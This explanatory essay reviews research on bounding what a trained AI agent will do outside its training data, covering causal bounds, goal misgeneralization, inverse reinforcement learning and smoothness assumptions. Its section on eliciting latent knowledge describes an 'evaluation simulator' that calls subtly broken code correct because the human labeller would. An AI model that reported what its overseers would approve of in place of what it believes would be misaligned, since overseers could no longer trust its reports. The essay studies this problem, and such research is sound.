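An agent may have trained in several environments, some of which already included part of the new intervention. Suppose the new environment fixes both blood pressure and diet, and 20 percent of patients in ordinary training had the required combination. The outcomes of the other 80 percent under the new intervention are unknown. If the agent also trained in a clinic where everyone took the blood pressure drug and 70 percent had the required diet, the clinic's data leave only 30 percent unknown. Under Theorem 2, the observer can take each action's lower and upper limits from whichever environments give the tightest ones. The resulting bound is at least as informative as the one from ordinary training alone. The proof that it is sharp covers the case of two environments that together fix every variable the new one fixes.

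In these cases the agent knows exactly what has changed, but often it would know less. It might know only that blood pressure has different causes at another hospital, and not what they are. Theorem 3 proves that the observer then cannot rule out any action, whatever the training data, because the gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1. To see why, suppose that in the agent's world model the change reverses every patient's blood pressure, from high to low or from low to high. Each patient then has the level they did not have in training, so grounding fixes none of the outcomes. In one compatible world model everyone recovers on treatment 0 and nobody on treatment 1, and in another the reverse happens.

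Data from the new environment can restore some information, even without outcomes. In the paper's example, 90 percent of a group of older patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40 percent in training. The agent learns this figure but not the reason for it. Theorem 4 assumes that only the causes of blood pressure differ, which is a strong assumption for a change of age group. Under this assumption, the older patients would respond to each treatment as training patients with the same blood pressure would.

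The agent chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for an older patient with high blood pressure. If everyone had high blood pressure, treatment 1 would fail at most 60 percent of patients, the ones whose outcomes the training data leave open. Even if all of these failures are among the 90 percent of patients who have high blood pressure, at least 30 of every 90 such patients recover, or 33 percent. Treatment 0 would cure at most 80 percent of all patients, so its recovery rate among those with high blood pressure is at most 80/90, or 89 percent. Treatment 1's recovery rate minus treatment 0's is therefore at least about −0.56, which the paper reports as −0.55.

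The bound for treatment 0 is −1, which gives no information. Bellot and colleagues warn that Theorem 4 is not always sharp, and here it is loose because the formula allows treatment 1 a recovery rate of 100/90, or 111 percent. Capping the rate at 100 percent raises the bound to about −0.89. If every older patient had high blood pressure, the bounds would return to −0.4 and −0.8. If only 70 percent did, the theorem would give −1 for both treatments.

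### Imperfect beliefs and a slightly different goal

An agent's beliefs about its training environment will rarely be exactly right. The paper's example of *approximate grounding* allows a total variation distance of 0.1, so the agent's probability for any event can be off by up to 10 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues sampled nearby probability distributions at random and took the lowest gaps they found, which were −0.55 for treatment 1 and −0.88 for treatment 0.

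Random sampling can miss the worst case, as it did here. For treatment 1, the worst beliefs reduce the 0.4 in the formula to 0.3 and the 0.2 to 0.1, which gives 0.3 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.6. For treatment 0, they reduce the 0.2 to 0.1, which gives −0.9. A claim is sound only if it uses these lower figures, although the difference is small.

The agent might also ignore small differences in utility. If it reliably avoids the worse action only when the difference exceeds some amount λ, the observer can rule out an action only when the lowest gap is above λ. When 70 percent of training patients had high blood pressure, the lowest gap in favor of treatment 1 was 0.05. This rules out treatment 0 for a perfect maximizer, but not for an agent with a λ of 0.1.

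The agent may instead have learned a proxy for the goal the observer has in mind. Suppose it maximizes its own measure of health, and that when a patient with high blood pressure recovers by the observer's measure, the patient also recovers by the agent's measure with a probability of at least α. The lowest gaps are then α × 0.4 − 1 for treatment 1 and α × 0.2 − 1 for treatment 0. An α of 0.9 gives −0.64 and −0.82, and an α of zero gives −1 for both.

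An α of 1 gives a bound of −0.6 for treatment 1, even though the bound for an agent with exactly the right goal was −0.4. This is because the assumption requires the agent's measure to count every recovered patient as healthy, but does not limit how many other patients it counts as healthy. A measure that counted everyone as healthy would satisfy the assumption perfectly. In the original calculation, type 1 patients added 0.2 to the bound because they had not recovered under treatment 0. If the agent's measure counts them as healthy, the 0.2 disappears and the bound is 0.4 + 0 − 1 = −0.6. The bound for treatment 0 is still −0.8, because every patient with high blood pressure who received treatment 1 recovered, so there were no failures to miscount.

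Adding an assumption about failures makes up most of the loss. If the agent's measure agrees on at least 90 percent of recoveries and at least 90 percent of failures, the bound for treatment 1 is 0.36 + 0.18 − 1 = −0.46. These bounds do not limit how the two measures relate outside training, where a learned goal may be unrelated to the intended one.

An observer might also want to know whether the agent's decisions are fair according to its own world model. Bellot and colleagues define fairness counterfactually: a decision is fair to someone if they would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as the other sex. Theorem 5 proves that observing the agent's behavior cannot narrow the answer at all. If 70 percent of one group do well, the world model may imply that anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the same people would have done well in the other group.

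*Perceived harm* is the probability, in the agent's world model, that the alternative would have cured a patient whom the chosen treatment fails. The agent's behavior narrows the range of values this probability could take. The formula printed in Theorem 6 has an error, since it gives a harm of 1 when both treatments always work and the harm should be 0. The corrected formula puts the perceived harm of choosing treatment 0 over treatment 1 in the training population between 20 and 60 percent.

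### Does the agent maximize expected utility?

Levine gives several reasons to expect agents to behave roughly as expected-utility maximizers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. An agent that breaks one of these conditions by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to trade around this cycle and end up poorer, so competition may eliminate such agents. Reinforcement learning also trains agents on an explicit numerical objective.

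Researchers who study bounded rationality would still object. As Levine notes, the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with their length. The allowance λ covers an agent's small errors, but not its reliance on a shortcut that worked in training and fails badly elsewhere. The paper illustrates λ only in theory and doesn't estimate it for a real agent.

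The bounds may also be unreliable for agents trained to follow rules. An agent trained never to take a certain kind of action may refuse such an action even when it has the highest expected utility, and Bellot and colleagues accept that this would change their predictions. Knowing the rule might make the agent easier to predict, but the bounds do not use that information.

### Does it have one coherent world model?

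Levine uses a thermostat to show how something can pursue a goal without a world model. If someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep cooling a room that is already too cold. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would need to track what causes what. Richens and Everitt made this precise in 2024 for agents that know which intervention has been made. If such an agent gets close to the best possible utility under every intervention in a large set, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from its choices.

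Bellot and colleagues defend their assumption by citing this result and a proof that agents with rational preferences over interventions behave as if they had a structural causal model. They also cite *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which shows that any agent able to generalize across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. That proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment and never randomizes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops both assumptions, which seldom hold in practice.

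These theorems imply that an agent that does well under every intervention on blood pressure must have a nearly correct model of what blood pressure does. An observer who knew the agent did this well could expect it to pick a nearly optimal treatment, and the agent's beliefs would no longer be a separate source of uncertainty. But the bounds are for agents that have shown competence only in training, and the theorems do not establish that one coherent world model also governs those agents' choices elsewhere.

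Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that real agents have uniformly accurate models. They prove that any imperfect agent of a simple kind will exceed any given failure rate below 100 percent on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, where a transition is a step from one state to another under a given action. Suppose an agent falls at most 5 percent short of the best possible success rate on goals that repeat a transition up to 49 times. If the transition's true probability is one half, the probability implied by the agent's behavior is within about 2.5 percentage points of it. For transitions that fail the test, any model built from the agent's behavior must differ from the real environment. An agent that passes for only some transitions could have accurate beliefs about some parts of a new situation and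 only habits for the rest, with no consistent preference gap to bound.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) observes that the world-model theorems also assume the agent knows which task or environment it faces. Bellot and colleagues likewise assume that it knows about the intervention. In the medical example, an agent that saw a high reading but did not know about the second drug would be handling a familiar input, and would presumably choose treatment 1, as it did in training. Its choice is harder to predict when it knows about the drug.

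Engineers who build control systems might object that the causal model's equations cannot form a cycle. The bounds may therefore be unreliable where feedback is important, for instance if a treatment changes blood pressure and the new blood pressure changes the next treatment.

### Did training include everything?

The paper assumes that every combination of the variables had positive probability in training, under every action. Its example violates this assumption, because treatment 1 never fails for a patient with high blood pressure. The calculations still hold, since they only require the agent to have taken every action in every context that occurred.

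Even this weaker condition is hard to meet. An agent that always chose the best action in training leaves no data on the others. If nobody ever received treatment 0, its recovery rate could be as high as 1, and no other treatment can have a lower limit above 1, so the observer can never rule out an action that the agent has not tried. Bellot and colleagues suggest that an agent might explore for a while before it settles on a policy. But the theory assumes that the agent maximizes utility in training, and the more consistently it does so, the less data it leaves on the other actions.

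The condition is also doubtful when there are many variables, because D'Amour and colleagues' work on overlap suggests that each additional feature makes it less likely that every kind of patient received every treatment. The bounds also assume unlimited data, so a combination of patient and treatment that appeared only twice in training satisfies the condition, but its recovery rate is still almost unknown. A separate clinical trial could supply the missing outcomes, but the observer would then have to assume that the agent's beliefs match the results of a trial it never learned from.

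## Bounds when the agent's goal is unknown

Bellot and colleagues' bounds require a known goal, or at least a proxy that stays correlated with it in the new environment. Training may produce an agent for which we have neither. Suppose a company trains a small courier robot that earns a point whenever it reaches a parcel, which then loads automatically. In every training episode the parcel lies under a lamp, so a robot that tried to reach the lamp would earn the same number of points as one that tried to reach the parcel. The company then uses the robot in a room with the parcel at the west end and the lamp at the east end.

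### Goals that agree in training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives formal definitions for this situation. It represents an environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph with separate nodes for facts about the world, the agent's decisions and the utility that training rewards. An agent is a rule that gives a policy for every distribution it might face, so the agent knows what has changed, as in Bellot and colleagues' work. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions, for a given utility, if its policy on each of them maximizes expected utility.

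Let *S* be the set of training distributions, *U* the utility that the developers reward, and *V* some other utility.

- Training is *ambiguous* between *U* and *V* if the two have the same optimal policies on every distribution in *S*.
- *V* *substantially diverges* from *U* if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for *V* does very badly by *U*.
- An agent *goal misgeneralizes* on new distributions if it is robustly capable for *U* on *S*, but on the new distributions it is robustly capable for *V* and does very badly by *U*.

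A proxy goal is a *V* that meets the first condition. For the courier, *U* rewards reaching the parcel and *V* rewards reaching the lamp, so a room with the parcel and the lamp in different places is a distinguishing situation. The third definition excludes incompetence, so a courier that gets stuck against a wall has not misgeneralized its goal. The paper sets no threshold for "very badly", so anyone who applies the definitions must decide how large a loss qualifies.

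Lemma 1 of the paper applies to a training process that may return any agent that is robustly capable for *U* on *S*. If training is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *V*, the process may return an agent that goal misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for *V* everywhere. Because training is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for *U* in training, so the process may return it. But it does very badly by *U* on some new distribution, since *V* diverges substantially from *U*.

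The proof uses only half of the ambiguity condition, that every policy optimal for *V* in training is also optimal for *U*. The reverse need not hold, so the lemma also covers stricter goals, such as reaching the parcel while keeping to the left, as long as keeping left loses no points.

### Is training indifferent?

Friedl and colleagues call a training process *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may return either. Lemma 1 depends mostly on this premise. Assuming that training might return any capable agent includes assuming that it might return the one whose goal is the lamp.

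A developer who denies the premise needs a reason to think that training favors one of two agents with identical scores. Demanding higher scores would not help. The paper gives the example of a process that keeps training until the agent passes a capability threshold. That process is not indifferent, because it excludes incapable agents, but the parcel-seeker and the lamp-seeker would both pass. The developer could argue from inductive bias if she knew that this kind of network learns to recognize parcels long before lamps. Or she could reward something besides behavior, such as a reading of the agent's internal representations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. Unless her reason excludes the lamp-seeker completely, it only makes that agent less likely, and the lemma still holds.

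She could also keep the premise and remove the ambiguity by putting some training parcels in the dark. This rules out the lamp as a proxy, but she can rule out only the proxies she has thought of.

### Correct code and approved code

Friedl and colleagues developed the lemma to study eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, even about things its developers cannot check. They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. In their example, an agent learns to label code as correct or incorrect from training labels that a human engineer supplies. The developers want it to label code accurately even when the bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find.

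If every training label is right, an agent that reports whether the code is correct gets a perfect score, and so does an agent that predicts what the engineer would say. The paper calls the second agent an *evaluation simulator*. The two give different answers on code that would fool the engineer, which the simulator calls correct even if its own model of the world implies that the code is broken. Theorem 5.2 uses Lemma 1 to show that training may return the simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and if training does not favor some capable agents over others.

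Theorem 5.1 gives a stronger conclusion when the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes in training, meaning that the best guess about the evaluator's answer sometimes differs from the best guess about the truth. Suppose the engineer misses every overflow bug, and 1 percent of the training examples contain one. An honest agent loses points on those examples and the simulator doesn't, so every agent that is optimal in training gives the wrong answer on them. This conclusion doesn't require a premise about indifference. Random mistakes don't have the same effect, because if the engineer mislabels 5 percent of examples at random, the best guess about the label is still the truth. The theorem covers almost all environments in which the agent's answer affects only its reward and the best policy depends on the distribution.

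If a team of experts corrected all the labels, Theorem 5.1 would no longer apply. But Theorem 5.2 would apply to the team, as long as there is some code the team would misjudge.

According to the paper's abstract, the impossibility result covers every feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior. Theorem 5.2 is narrower because it also assumes indifference. A training process that scores only behavior can still favor honesty, since the network's design and starting weights also affect which agent it produces. The theorem rules out certainty that an agent is honest, but it gives no probability, so it is compatible with a process that returns an honest agent almost every time.

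### From a set of goals to a bound

If we assume nothing about the courier's goal, the chance that it takes the parcel in the new room could be anywhere from 0 to 1, because the training data contain no similar rooms. Assuming that the courier competently pursues *some* goal does not narrow this interval. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that any behavior is optimal for a reward that gives one point for each action in that behavior and zero for any other action.

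The observer has to limit which goals she considers possible. Suppose she assumes that the agent competently pursues either the parcel or the lamp. She can then work out the best actions for each goal in a new situation, and the agent must take an action that is best for at least one of the two goals.

| New situation | If it wants the parcel | If it wants the lamp | Sound claim |
|---|---|---|---|
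| Unfamiliar room, parcel under the lamp | goes to the parcel | goes to the parcel | It takes the parcel |
| Parcel at the west end, lamp at the east end | goes west | goes east | It goes to the parcel or the lamp |
| Parcel on the only route to the lamp | goes to the parcel | passes the parcel, which loads | It takes the parcel |
| Parcel but no lamp | goes to the parcel | could do anything | None |

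The unfamiliar room is outside the training support, but the observer can still predict exactly what the agent will do there because both goals lead to the same action. When the goals lead to different actions, she can predict "parcel or lamp" but not which one. A single trained agent then takes the parcel with probability 0 or 1, while the share of many retrained agents that take it could be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent reaches its target only 95 percent of the time, she can claim only "parcel or lamp, with probability at least 95 percent".

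That may be all the company needs to know. If the best routes to both ends of the room avoid the stairs, a perfectly competent agent will not fall down them, whichever goal it has. The claim also holds if the agent values both objects, since it would still go to one of them first. But it fails if there is no lamp, because an agent that wants the lamp then has nothing to gain from any action.

The claim also fails if the list of goals is incomplete. For example, if the lamp always hung in the north corner during training, an agent could have learned to go north. The training data can rule out goals on the list, but they cannot show that the list contains every goal that fits them.

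### What behavior reveals about a reward

The observer might try to shorten the list using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backward from the agent's behavior to the reward that would explain it. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which each action moves the agent from one state to another with some probability, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

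Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds. Following Manski, they describe this set instead of adding assumptions until only one reward is left. They do so by listing the changes to a reward that would leave the data the same.

One such change is *potential shaping*, which assigns any number Φ(*s*) to each state *s* and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. The added terms cancel along any path, except for −Φ at the starting state, so every path from the same start gains or loses the same amount and the agent's best choice is unchanged. This holds in every environment with the same discount factor, so potential shaping does no harm when the environment changes.

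The paper's second kind of change, *S′-redistribution*, is more troublesome. It moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose the courier can open a door that leads to a parcel or a lamp with equal probability. The door is worth 0.5 on average if the parcel gives a reward of 1 and the lamp 0, or the reverse. No amount of data on the agent's choices in this building can distinguish these two rewards. In a building where the door leads to the parcel 90 percent of the time, the door is worth 0.9 under the first reward and 0.1 under the second. If the agent could instead take a guaranteed reward of 0.3, it would open the door under the first reward but not under the second.

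Theorem 4.2 of the paper shows that if the probabilities of an action's results change in a new environment, then for any average value we choose, some reward that fits the old data gives the action that value in the new environment. For example, the door is worth −5 in the second building if the parcel's reward is −6.375 and the lamp's is 7.375, and these rewards still average 0.5 in the first building.

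The theorem allows rewards of any size. If the door's chance of leading to the parcel rises only from 50 to 51 percent, the door can be worth −5 only if the parcel's reward is −274.5. An observer who can assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 gets a useful bound, because the door must then be worth between 0.49 and 0.51. If the chance rises to 90 percent, the same assumption bounds the door's worth between 0.1 and 0.9.

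In these calculations, the observer can learn the average value of an action. If she sees only which actions are optimal, she knows less, because any reward that makes the same actions optimal fits what she sees. If she sees only the paths that an optimal agent takes, her observations barely constrain the rewards in states the agent never visits. For the courier, those states include every room where the parcel and the lamp are apart.

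Most of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. All the rewards that fit an optimal policy have the same optimal policies in that environment, so someone who wants to reproduce the behavior can use any of them.

### Adding a second environment

If the observer also learns that the door is worth 0.9 in the second building, only rewards of 1 for the parcel and 0 for the lamp satisfy both averages. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for agents that receive a bonus for randomness. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so the frequencies show how much better one action is than another.

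Even these frequencies do not determine the reward in a single environment. If there are 10 locations and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The agent's action probabilities must add up to 1 at each location, so they supply only 30 independent numbers, and 10 remain free. Cao and colleagues prove that these 10 can be the values of the locations, meaning the total reward, including the bonus, that the agent expects from each one onward. For any choice of values *v*, exactly one reward explains the behavior:

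reward(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (average of *v* over the next location)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* at location *s*, and λ is the size of the randomness bonus.

The ambiguity arises because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for what it leads to. If a courier keeps entering a lit hallway, it may value the hallway or something beyond it. Blocking the far exit would help the observer find out which. In the formula, the reward is the same in both environments, but the second environment adds its own 10 unknown values. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives 40 equations in 20 unknowns. If the environments are different enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which does not affect behavior. Changing the discount factor can also be enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions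 for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails when shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce identical rewards. If the environments are similar, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer design the agent's environments. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square called x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square called y on the way. A maze with different walls shows that y is rewarding too, and another shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

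If the observer could set the transition probabilities freely, she could learn the rewards of 100 states to within 1 percent of the range between best and worst using about 20 environments. She would first offer the agent direct choices between pairs of states, halving the number of candidates for the best state each time, and find the worst state in the same way. She would then offer a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst ones, and adjust the odds until the agent was indifferent. The scale and zero point of the rewards would remain unknown, but neither affects what the agent does. With only one environment, the errors can be large. In simulated mazes whose best square was worth 10, the most accurate single-maze method was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

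All these results assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment and pursues it well in each. This is reasonable for a mouse, whose tastes stay the same from one maze to the next. For a trained model, both assumptions concern behavior outside the training support. If the developer retrains the model in the second environment, she may also change its goal. If she only watches it there, she has tested one new situation and needs the assumptions to draw conclusions about others. Under these assumptions, if the courier goes to the lamp in one room that separates the two objects, she can predict that it will go to the lamp in the next.

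### Goals or mistakes

Suppose the courier goes to the lamp. It may want the lamp and be good at reaching it, or it may want the parcel and mistake the lamp for it. Or it may want to avoid lamps and always choose the worst available action for that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call each of these a *planner–reward pair*, where the planner is whatever turns a reward into behavior, well or badly. They wrote about inferring human preferences, but the same problem arises for any agent that may be irrational. They prove that for any behavior and any reward, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward, so we can't infer anything about the reward from behavior without assumptions about the planner. Observing the courier in more environments may not help, because the first and third explanations predict the same actions everywhere.

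Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior is not enough to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that some absurd pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behavior. In one, the agent has no goal and its planner lists the behavior. In another, the agent is rewarded for exactly the actions it takes. A program for the behavior needs only a few more instructions to produce either pair. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so a sensible goal and its opposite are about equally simple.

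They also argue for the conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than these absurd ones. A reasonable account of a person has to include many details about human biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But human behavior is complex too, and the reasonable account might still be the shortest program that generates it. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, since they have to include a program for the same behavior. However, a reasonable pair also determines how far each decision falls short of the best one, which a bare description of behavior does not. The reasonable pair should therefore be longer, unless some short procedure can extract people's biases from their behavior, and nobody has found one.

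The argument might also prove too much. One can split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in absurd ways, for instance by letting the laws list every event, yet a preference for simplicity serves physicists well. But a physicist who could predict the result of every possible experiment would have little left to explain, while someone who could predict everything a person would do might still not know which actions were mistakes.

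An observer who only wants to predict the courier doesn't need to choose between explanations that always predict the same behavior, but she does need to know whether the agent wants the lamp or is mistaking it for the parcel, because a brighter parcel might change its behavior only if it is mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people choose between explanations using shared *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The courier's developer has some evidence for her assumptions because she knows which behavior the training rewarded. She therefore has reason to think the agent is competent at something that earned reward in training, but she still has to assume that this competence extends to rooms where the parcel and the lamp are apart.

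## Narrowing the bounds by assuming smoothness, shape or stable mechanisms

An observer who doesn't know what goal a model pursues can still assume that its behavior changes slowly from one input to the next, that it changes in only one direction, or that the processes behind the training data will stay the same. Assumptions like these connect unfamiliar inputs to familiar ones, whereas Manski showed that continuity alone does not.

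### A cap on how fast behavior changes

Let a model's *harm score* at an input be the probability that its output there is harmful. Suppose this score never changes by more than *L* per unit of distance between inputs. Mathematicians call such a function *L*-Lipschitz. If a familiar input *x*₀ has the score *f*(*x*₀), then any other input *x* satisfies

*f*(*x*₀) − *L* × *d* ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*₀) + *L* × *d*

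where *d* is the distance between *x* and *x*₀. Suppose the score is 0.1 at the edge of the support and *L* is 0.5. At 0.6 units from the edge, the score can have risen by at most 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it is at most 0.4. Two units away, the formula allows a score of 1.1, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The upper limit stops being useful at 1.8 units.

Each familiar input gives its own interval, and the score must lie in all of them. The observer therefore uses the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. This bound is sharp, because a function that follows the upper limit everywhere also obeys the cap. If 2 percent of deployment inputs are off-support, and each lies within 0.6 units of a familiar input with a score of 0.1 or less, the off-support inputs add at most 0.8 percentage points to the overall harm rate. Without the cap, they could add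 2 points.

A cap suits averages and probabilities better than yes-or-no rules. In the warehouse, let the distance between two crates be the number of features on which they differ. In the training data, blue crates with round labels score 1 for the cold room and white crates with square labels score 0. These are two steps apart, so *L* is at least 0.5. If *L* is exactly 0.5, a blue crate with a square label must score 0.5, since it is one step from each. But none of the four rules gives that score, because they all jump from 0 to 1 in a single step somewhere. That jump requires an *L* of 1, which allows any score from 0 to 1 for the mixed crates.

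### Evaluating a policy where no data overlap

In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander use a Lipschitz cap to estimate how well a new decision policy would do from the records of an old one. For example, a news site may want to know the click rate under a new rule for choosing articles, although the old rule never showed some of the articles to some of the visitors. The researchers split the click rate into two parts. Importance weighting gives the part that comes from choices the old policy sometimes made. For the other choices, they solve two linear programs, which find the smallest and largest values of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Each visitor *i* gets an unknown average outcome *t*ᵢ, and the program for the lower end is:

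minimize the sum of *t*ᵢ over visitors without data, weighted by how often the new policy would make the choice

subject to |*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ| ≤ *L* × *d*(*i*, *j*) for every pair of visitors, and *t*ᵢ = the fitted average wherever there are data

Maximizing the same sum gives the upper end. With 10,000 visitors there are about 50 million pairs, and a general-purpose solver's running time can grow with the fifth power of the number of visitors, but the solution has a simple formula. For each visitor *i* without data, the lowest possible outcome is the highest value of (fitted average at *j*) − *L* × *d*(*i*, *j*) among visitors *j* with data. Two visitors without data never tighten each other's limits, because the path from a visitor with data is never shorter through one of them than it is directly. Computing time then grows only with the square of the number of visitors. The formula fails if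 the analyst also assumes that outcomes only rise with some feature.

The researchers tried the method on records from Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen articles at random. They kept only the records that a more selective policy would have produced, then evaluated policies that showed more articles to more visitors. In the hardest case, 16.8 percent of the data points lacked overlap, and an *L* of 1 made the interval 73.5 percent narrower than the no-assumption bound. In the easiest case, 4.3 percent lacked overlap and the interval was 91.5 percent narrower. Predictions from the fitted model alone overestimated the click rate. For the larger values of *L*, the intervals consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the random data.

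Narrower intervals have more statistical error because their endpoints depend on a fitted curve. With eight features, cutting an endpoint's mean squared error by a factor of ten can take 100,000 times as much data.

The data can show that *L* is too small, since the outcomes for two familiar inputs may differ by more than the cap allows. In simulations built from a yeast dataset, an *L* of 1 was compatible with 79 percent of samples of 1,000 but only 0.2 percent of samples of 2,000. An *L* of 2 was compatible with almost every sample of 5,000 but only 11 percent of samples of 10,000. Caps of 3 or more were compatible with every sample but barely constrained the outcome. With an *L* of 5, a difference of 0.2 in one feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, is enough to allow any outcome.

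Data cannot show that *L* is large enough, because the function may be steeper outside the support, and the interval can then miss the true value. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the decision and finding which values of *L* would justify it. A site that would adopt one of their policies only if its click rate were at least 4.5 percent can be sure the rate is that high if *L* is at most 0.5. The site's managers can then debate whether that cap is believable. They also have to consider how to measure distance, because inputs with many features are mostly far apart, which makes the bounds loose.

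### Slopes no more extreme than those already seen

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, let the data set the cap. They assume that a function's slope outside the support stays between the smallest and largest slopes found inside it. For a single feature and a point *x* above the edge *x*₀, this gives

*f*(*x*₀) + (smallest slope) × (*x* − *x*₀) ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*₀) + (largest slope) × (*x* − *x*₀)

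Suppose the data covers crates that weigh between 5 and 15 kilos, the breakage rate rises by between 1 and 3 percentage points per kilo over that range, and 30 percent of crates break at 15 kilos. If the slope stays within those limits beyond the data, the rate at 20 kilos is between 35 and 45 percent. A Lipschitz cap of 3 points per kilo would give a range of 15 to 45 percent, because it also allows the rate to fall. If the slope were the same throughout the data, the two limits would coincide and the bounds would become a single straight line extending the data.

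Another version of the assumption bounds the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose the slope has reached 3 points per kilo at 15 kilos and has been growing by between 0.1 and 0.3 points with each extra kilo. If the curvature stays in that range, the breakage rate at 20 kilos is between about 46 and 49 percent. This interval doesn't overlap the first one. Both versions fit the data equally well, but at most one of them is true, because the first requires that the slope never exceed 3 and the second has it growing past 3.

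Data can sometimes refute either version, but only if they lie on both sides of a gap. If the breakage rate were flat at 10 percent up to 10 kilos and flat at 50 percent from 15 kilos on, it would have to rise somewhere between 10 and 15 kilos, even though every slope in the data is zero.

An analyst can also test the assumption by hiding part of the data and trying to predict it. Pfister and Bühlmann did this with measurements of trees and abalone, using 80 percent prediction intervals. They divided each dataset into eight parts and predicted each part from the other seven. Ordinary methods worked well when the data were divided at random. But when the data were divided by size, so that the hidden part contained sizes missing from the rest, the ordinary intervals contained the true value too rarely in some parts. Intervals adjusted for extrapolation avoided this but were somewhat too wide.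 This is good evidence for the assumption within the measured range of sizes, and weaker evidence for trees larger than any measured.

The width of the interval also measures how risky a prediction is, and can do so better than distance from the data. If breakage doesn't depend on a crate's color, an unusual color adds nothing to the width. In simulations designed to satisfy the assumption, half of the test points were outside the support. Sorting the points by distance only separated the half inside the support from the half outside it, but sorting by width picked out about 75 percent of the points before errors began to rise.

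An analyst who needs a single prediction can use the midpoint, here 40 percent, which minimizes the worst-case squared error. But if the assumption is false, both the midpoint and the interval may be far off. For example, if crates above 18 kilos need a different kind of box that always splits, the breakage rate at 20 kilos is 100 percent.

### Patterns that only rise, or repeat

A *monotone* function never falls as some feature rises. Its value at a new input is therefore at least its value at any familiar input below and at most its value at any familiar input above. Beyond the edge of the data, only one of these limits applies. If breakage never falls with weight, the rate at 20 kilos is at least 30 percent but could be 100 percent. An upper limit on harm therefore requires tests on inputs more dangerous than the ones in question. The data can refute monotonicity by showing a fall, but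 only within the support. In the warehouse example, assuming monotonicity doesn't narrow the bounds, because all four rules are monotone in the number of signs that a crate is cold.

An analyst can instead assume that the pattern repeats. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) contrasts this with assuming that it is a polynomial, using a sine wave and a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. The two differ by less than 0.01 between −π and π, so the training loss is practically the same whichever assumption is true. At 2π, however, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. An analyst who gives a network sin *x* and cos *x* instead of *x* has assumed repetition. Every new input then falls on a circle that the training inputs already cover, so the network only has to interpolate.

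### When combinations become exactly predictable

A function of two features is *additive* if each feature contributes a fixed amount, whatever the value of the other. In the warehouse, this implies that

*f*(blue, square) + *f*(white, round) = *f*(blue, round) + *f*(white, square) = 1 + 0 = 1

For yes-or-no rules, additivity leaves only "follow the lid" and "follow the label", the same two left by the earlier assumption that the model responds to exactly one feature. The other two rules are not additive, because the lid's effect depends on the label. Observing the model's answer on one mixed crate would then determine its answer on the other.

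Additivity is often false for the combinations people care about most, such as drugs that are harmless separately and dangerous together. Suppose an outcome equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *c* × *x*₁ × *x*₂ plus random noise, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the doses of two drugs. In experiments that give only one drug at a time, the product is always zero, so the data fit every value of *c* equally well. When both doses are 1, the average outcome is 2 + *c*, so the data put no bounds on it.

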